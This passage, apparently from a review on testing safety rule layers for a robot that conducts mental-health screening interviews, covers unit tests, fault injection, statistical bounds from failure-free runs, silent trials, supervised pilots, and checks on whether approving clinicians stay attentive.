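The rule layer is not on the list. Cenacchi and colleagues conclude from the second ablation that the turn manager, and "not post-hoc safety alone", prevents interruptions. This is plausible because a layer that checks only probes cannot control interruptions, but the finding provides no evidence about the probes.

The paper also doesn't report the number of overrides, the missed-risk rate (the share of harmful actions that the layer accepted) or the false-override rate (the share of acceptable actions that it blocked). The published results are consistent with a layer that never acted and with one that blocked every second probe. The team could find the number of overrides with little effort, because the system is supposed to have logged each one. Training lasted about 3,000 interviews of 25 turns, or 75,000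 turns.

### Six stages of testing

The sequence below starts with tests that can't hurt anyone. The measures and stopping conditions are suggestions, and a team should set its own before it sees any results.

| Stage | Measure | Stop and repair the system if |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | Share of cases in which a rule gives the expected result | Any result is wrong |
| Rule conflicts | Situations with no permitted action, or with contradictory instructions | Any such situation can occur |
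| Injected faults | Share of faults that lead to the planned fallback, and the delay | The robot probes while a risk result is missing |
| Simulated patients, with and without the layer | Missed-risk rate, false-override rate and added delay | The upper bound on missed risks exceeds the limit that clinicians set |
| Silent running beside a clinician | Agreement with the clinician, and false alerts per interview | The layer misses acute risk that the clinician noticed |
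| Supervised pilot | Interventions by the supervisor, and distress during and after the interview | A patient comes to serious harm, or the layer misses acute risk |

**Unit tests** check one rule at a time. Some rules are simple enough to test completely. Take the invented whitelist entry for the seventh PCL-C item, which allows a probe only if items 4, 5 and 6 all have scores of 3 or lower, the agent has used fewer than two probes on the topic, and there is no risk flag. Each of the three items can have a score from 1 to 5 or no score, the agent can have used zero, one or two probes, and the flag can be on or off:

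6 × 6 × 6 × 3 × 2 = 1,296 combinations

Of the 1,296 possible combinations, the rule should allow the probe in 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 54 and refuse it in the other 1,242. A computer can test them all in moments. Testing every combination also catches the most likely mistake, treating a missing score as a low one.

Unit tests of individual rules don't reveal conflicts between them. Suppose a patient asks the robot to stop recording and then mentions suicide. The privacy rule forbids storing the patient's words, but the hand-over rule requires passing them to a clinician. A layer with 20 rules has 190 pairs to check for such conflicts, and the team should decide in advance which rule takes priority in each one.

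**Injected faults** are failures that testers cause on purpose. They can disconnect the microphone, delay the risk check, return a blank score or switch off the clinician's phone. A lost network connection is harmless before the first question but dangerous just after a disclosure, so testers can inject each fault at every turn. For ten faults and a 37-turn interview, that makes 370 tests.

The Macquarie team did not compare interviews with the rule layer on and off, but simulated patients make this possible. The team should run the same simulated patients under both conditions. When the layer is off, it should still record what it would have blocked. Clinicians should then judge the proposed probes without knowing the layer's decisions.

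Suppose the system proposes 2,000 probes and clinicians consider 100 of them harmful. The layer blocks 80 of the harmful probes and 220 of the other 1,900, so its missed-risk rate is 20% and its false-override rate is about 12% (220 / 1,900). A useful baseline is a layer that also blocks 300 probes, but at random. It would stop about 15 harmful ones, so a team that counted only the drop in harmful questions would give even a useless layer some credit for making the robot ask less.

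The team should also test a policy trained without the layer. A policy trained with the layer may have learned to rely on it, so switching the layer off afterwards could exaggerate the layer's value.

### How much a run without failures proves

Suppose the layer gets through every simulated interview without a failure. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If each interview has a probability p of failure, the chance of no failures in n independent interviews is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

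(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. With one interview for each of the 276 Macquarie patients, the bound is 3/276, or about 1.1%. A layer with a perfect test record could therefore still fail up to about 11 times a year in a clinic that runs 1,000 interviews annually. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 interviews with no failures, or about 4,700 with one.

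The 95% level is a convention. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends a formula that works for other levels too. At 99%, the 3 becomes about 4.6, and the bound for 276 interviews rises to 1.7%.

The calculation also depends on how thoroughly the testers looked for failures, as *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* points out for drug trials. For a rule layer, they also have to count disclosures rather than interviews, because an interview in which nobody mentions suicide doesn't test how the layer responds to a disclosure. If 2% of 276 patients disclose acute risk, the test contains only five or six disclosures. The simple rule is inaccurate for such small numbers, but the exact formula gives an upper bound of about 39% on the failure rate if six disclosures are all handled correctly. A team should therefore write many more disclosures into the simulation than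 a clinic would see, and calculate the bound for those separately.

### Why 3,000 simulated interviews may count as far fewer

The rule of three requires independent runs. To reach 3,000 interviews with 276 patients, the simulator has to use each patient about 11 times, and a patient who causes no trouble the first time will probably cause none the next. A standard correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per patient and ρ is the correlation between them. If ρ is 0.5, the 3,000 interviews are worth only about 500:

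3,000 / (1 + 10 × 0.5) = 500

The upper bound is then about 0.6%, six times the target. Even different patients may not be independent, because if one language model writes all their answers, they may all mention suicidal thoughts in the same direct way. A detector that recognizes one such mention will then recognize the others.

The patients also need to resemble the people who will use the clinic. The Macquarie team held back 20% of its patients, about 55, and reports that the three methods ranked in the same order on them. This shows that the ranking didn't depend on particular training patients. But the 55 come from the same English recordings as the rest, so this test can't show how the system would do with anyone else.

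Those recordings are particularly weak on trauma. In *SimClinician*, Cenacchi, Cao and Richards (2025) worked with 276 interviews from the same corpus and found too few people with post-traumatic stress to produce reliable probabilities for it. These patients may therefore test the trauma rules least, even though those rules matter most.

Simulations can also leave out the people who find interviews hardest. *When Patients Cut In* (2026) examines how clinical agents handle interruptions, but its simulator has one default personality and doesn't vary demographics or voice. Its authors warn that failures may mostly affect patients who interrupt because they are anxious. A team can reduce this problem by having clinicians and former patients write difficult cases, but it still needs real interviews to find the cases they missed.

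### Silent running

*AI as an intervention* describes a silent trial as one in which a system runs in the background on real cases without influencing anyone's decisions. To test an interviewing agent this way, a clinician would conduct the interview while the software listened, proposed its own probes and recorded what the rule layer would have done with them. The patient would need to agree beforehand.

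Such trials can reveal failures that earlier tests missed. *Artificial intelligence for vascular minimally invasive surgery* describes a medical model, built by Kwong and co-authors, that had an AUROC of 0.90 in development. AUROC measures how well a model separates two groups, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The model scored 0.50 in its first silent evaluation and, after repairs, 0.85 and 0.91 on two further silent datasets.

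There is no formal guidance on running silent trials in healthcare, according to a review cited in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* lists useful checks, including ones for delays, missing data, performance in different groups and patients the model wasn't built for. All of these apply to an interviewer.

During silent running, the patient answers the clinician's questions, so the conversation soon departs from the one the robot would have had. The trial can measure how often the layer misses or wrongly flags real answers, but not how a patient would react to the robot's next question.

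If, during a silent trial, the layer flags a sign of suicide risk that the clinician overlooked, a second clinician should see the flag before the patient leaves. Hiding it for the sake of the experiment would be indefensible.

### Robot coaches tested with people

The closest earlier work with people is VITA, a coaching system for a child-sized humanoid robot. Spitale, Axelsson and Gunes (2023) tested it with 17 employees of a technology company, who each had four weekly sessions of about ten minutes on subjects such as gratitude and accomplishment. After each answer, the policy chose whether to summarise, ask a follow-up or ask for another memory. The policy kept learning during the sessions, and its reward rose when people spoke for longer and looked more positive.

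The participants' scores improved on four of six well-being scales. The study had no control group, so the weekly break for reflection might have helped just as much without the robot. Two researchers also monitored each session from another room.

VITA included a detector for "interaction ruptures", moments when a person feels awkward or the robot makes a mistake. The detector had found 53% of ruptures in earlier recordings, but it found none in the four-week study. Spitale and colleagues then checked five randomly chosen video clips and found about three ruptures per session, including interruptions and long waits. If that was typical, the study's 68 planned sessions contained about 200 ruptures, and the detector should have found over 100 at its earlier rate. The researchers acknowledge that it may not have worked in the new setting. A rule layer's count of its own failures can be falsely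 reassuring in the same way, which is another reason to review the turns it accepted.

VITA also had a simple rule layer. A moderation service checked what the person and the language model said. If the person mentioned something like self-harm, the robot would reply "I found your answer very inappropriate", end the session and call a researcher. This rule would pass a unit test because the robot stops and gets help, but a person who had just disclosed self-harm would hear a reprimand. Testing therefore needs to include clinicians and former patients listening to every template spoken aloud in context. The moderation check also slowed the robot's replies, and some participants complained about the waits.

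The study excluded 8 of 25 volunteers because they scored above 9 on questionnaires for anxiety and depression. That was a sensible precaution for a first study, but the PHQ-8 uses the same cut-off, so VITA's results come from people whom a depression interview should classify as not depressed.

Later studies haven't closed this gap. In *A Robot-Led Intervention for Emotion Regulation* (2025), researchers first tried the robot's safety measures with five students and two well-being advisers, then ran five sessions over two weeks. In *Informing Robot Wellbeing Coach Design through Longitudinal Analysis of Human-AI Dialogue* (2026), researchers accepted students with PHQ-9 scores below 15, which allows moderate symptoms, but the coach gave no diagnostic or crisis advice. *Design and Evaluation of a Culturally Adapted Multimodal Virtual Agent* (2026) is closest in subject because its Arabic-speaking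 agent screens for post-traumatic stress. The paper reports no critical safety failures in testing, but the soldiers who rated the agent watched a demonstration and weren't interviewed.

### A supervised pilot

A trial in general medicine is a good model for the last stage. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested Google's AMIE, which asks patients about their symptoms by text before an appointment. A doctor watched every conversation live and had to stop it for four reasons: an immediate concern about harm to the patient or others, significant distress related to the AI, potential clinical harm, or a request from the patient. After the first ten patients, the team paused recruitment and reviewed all the data.

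The doctors stopped none of the 100 completed conversations. By the rule of three, the true rate of such stops could still be up to about 3%. The team switched to a faster language model after 50 patients, so the bound for either version alone is about 6%. The doctors also spoke up three times, once to correct AMIE about the date of an operation. None of these counted as a stop, so a pilot should record every intervention, however small.

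AMIE's trial excluded mental-health complaints because nobody had validated the system for them. One patient still wanted help with a mental-health problem, and the team had to withdraw that person during the conversation. An agent designed to interview people with mild symptoms will likewise meet people with severe ones, so the pilot needs crisis support from its first session.

The second stop criterion also needs adapting. Questions about trauma can upset someone even when a clinician asks them well, and a supervisor can't easily tell how much of the distress comes from the robot. It would be better to pause whenever the patient seems distressed, ask whether they want to continue, and have someone call them a few days later.

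*Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which even motivated people struggled to watch for rare events for more than 30 minutes. A 33-turn interview takes about 25 minutes, so a supervisor can watch one but shouldn't watch several in a row without a break. Actors playing patients in crisis can test whether supervisors are still paying attention.

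The team should keep testing after the pilot. Scult and colleagues describe a coaching chatbot from Grow Therapy that held over 350,000 conversations in ten months. The company employs three of the paper's five authors. Clinicians reviewed flagged conversations and a random sample of the rest. They found that the safety system was unnecessarily sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis resources, and the company changed the system's thresholds. Scult and colleagues say this reduced false alarms without weakening detection, but they give no figures. After any such change to a rule layer, the team should repeat the earlier tests, because a threshold that flags fewer people with panic-like symptoms could also miss a real crisis.

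### Whether clinicians check what they approve

If a clinician has to approve each probe during the pilot, the test also measures how carefully the clinician reviews them. A clinician who has approved 400 harmless probes may approve the next one without reading it, and the log will still record that a human checked it.

In SimClinician, the Macquarie group studies how clinicians respond to an AI's diagnostic suggestions. Clinicians judge the AI's estimate of a patient's depression and post-traumatic stress, and can accept it, raise it, lower it or defer the decision. The researchers ran about 480,000 simulated decisions under 48 conditions. Requiring one confirming click before a clinician could change the estimate raised acceptance by 22.9 percentage points.

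No clinicians took part, and the result follows largely from how the simulation was programmed. Each simulated clinician chooses an action at random, with set probabilities. When the confirming click is on, the program turns a choice to change the estimate into an acceptance if that choice had a probability below a threshold, so the rule can only increase acceptance. Suppose a clinician would accept with probability 0.5, lower the estimate with probability 0.3 and raise it with probability 0.2. With a threshold of 0.25, every decision to raise it becomes an acceptance, and the acceptance rate goes from 50% to 70%. It is still unknown how much a confirming click would change real clinicians' behaviour.

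Cenacchi and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated clinicians are simple and warn against confusing gains in simulation with clinical benefit. They recommend running a small pilot with real clinicians, then adjusting the simulation to match what those clinicians do. But they call the click a "calibrated guardrail", which assumes that more agreement with the AI is safer. That depends on whether the AI is right, which the acceptance rate doesn't measure. In a pilot interview, an extra click before refusing a probe would push the clinician towards letting the robot ask it. If either choice needs an extra step, it should be approving the probe.

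A team can measure clinicians' attention without involving patients. It can replay old interviews to a clinician, with 40 harmful probes hidden among 800 proposals, and count how many of the harmful probes the clinician approves. A clinician who approves 6 of the 40 has missed 15% of them. The team should run the test at both the beginning and the end of a shift.
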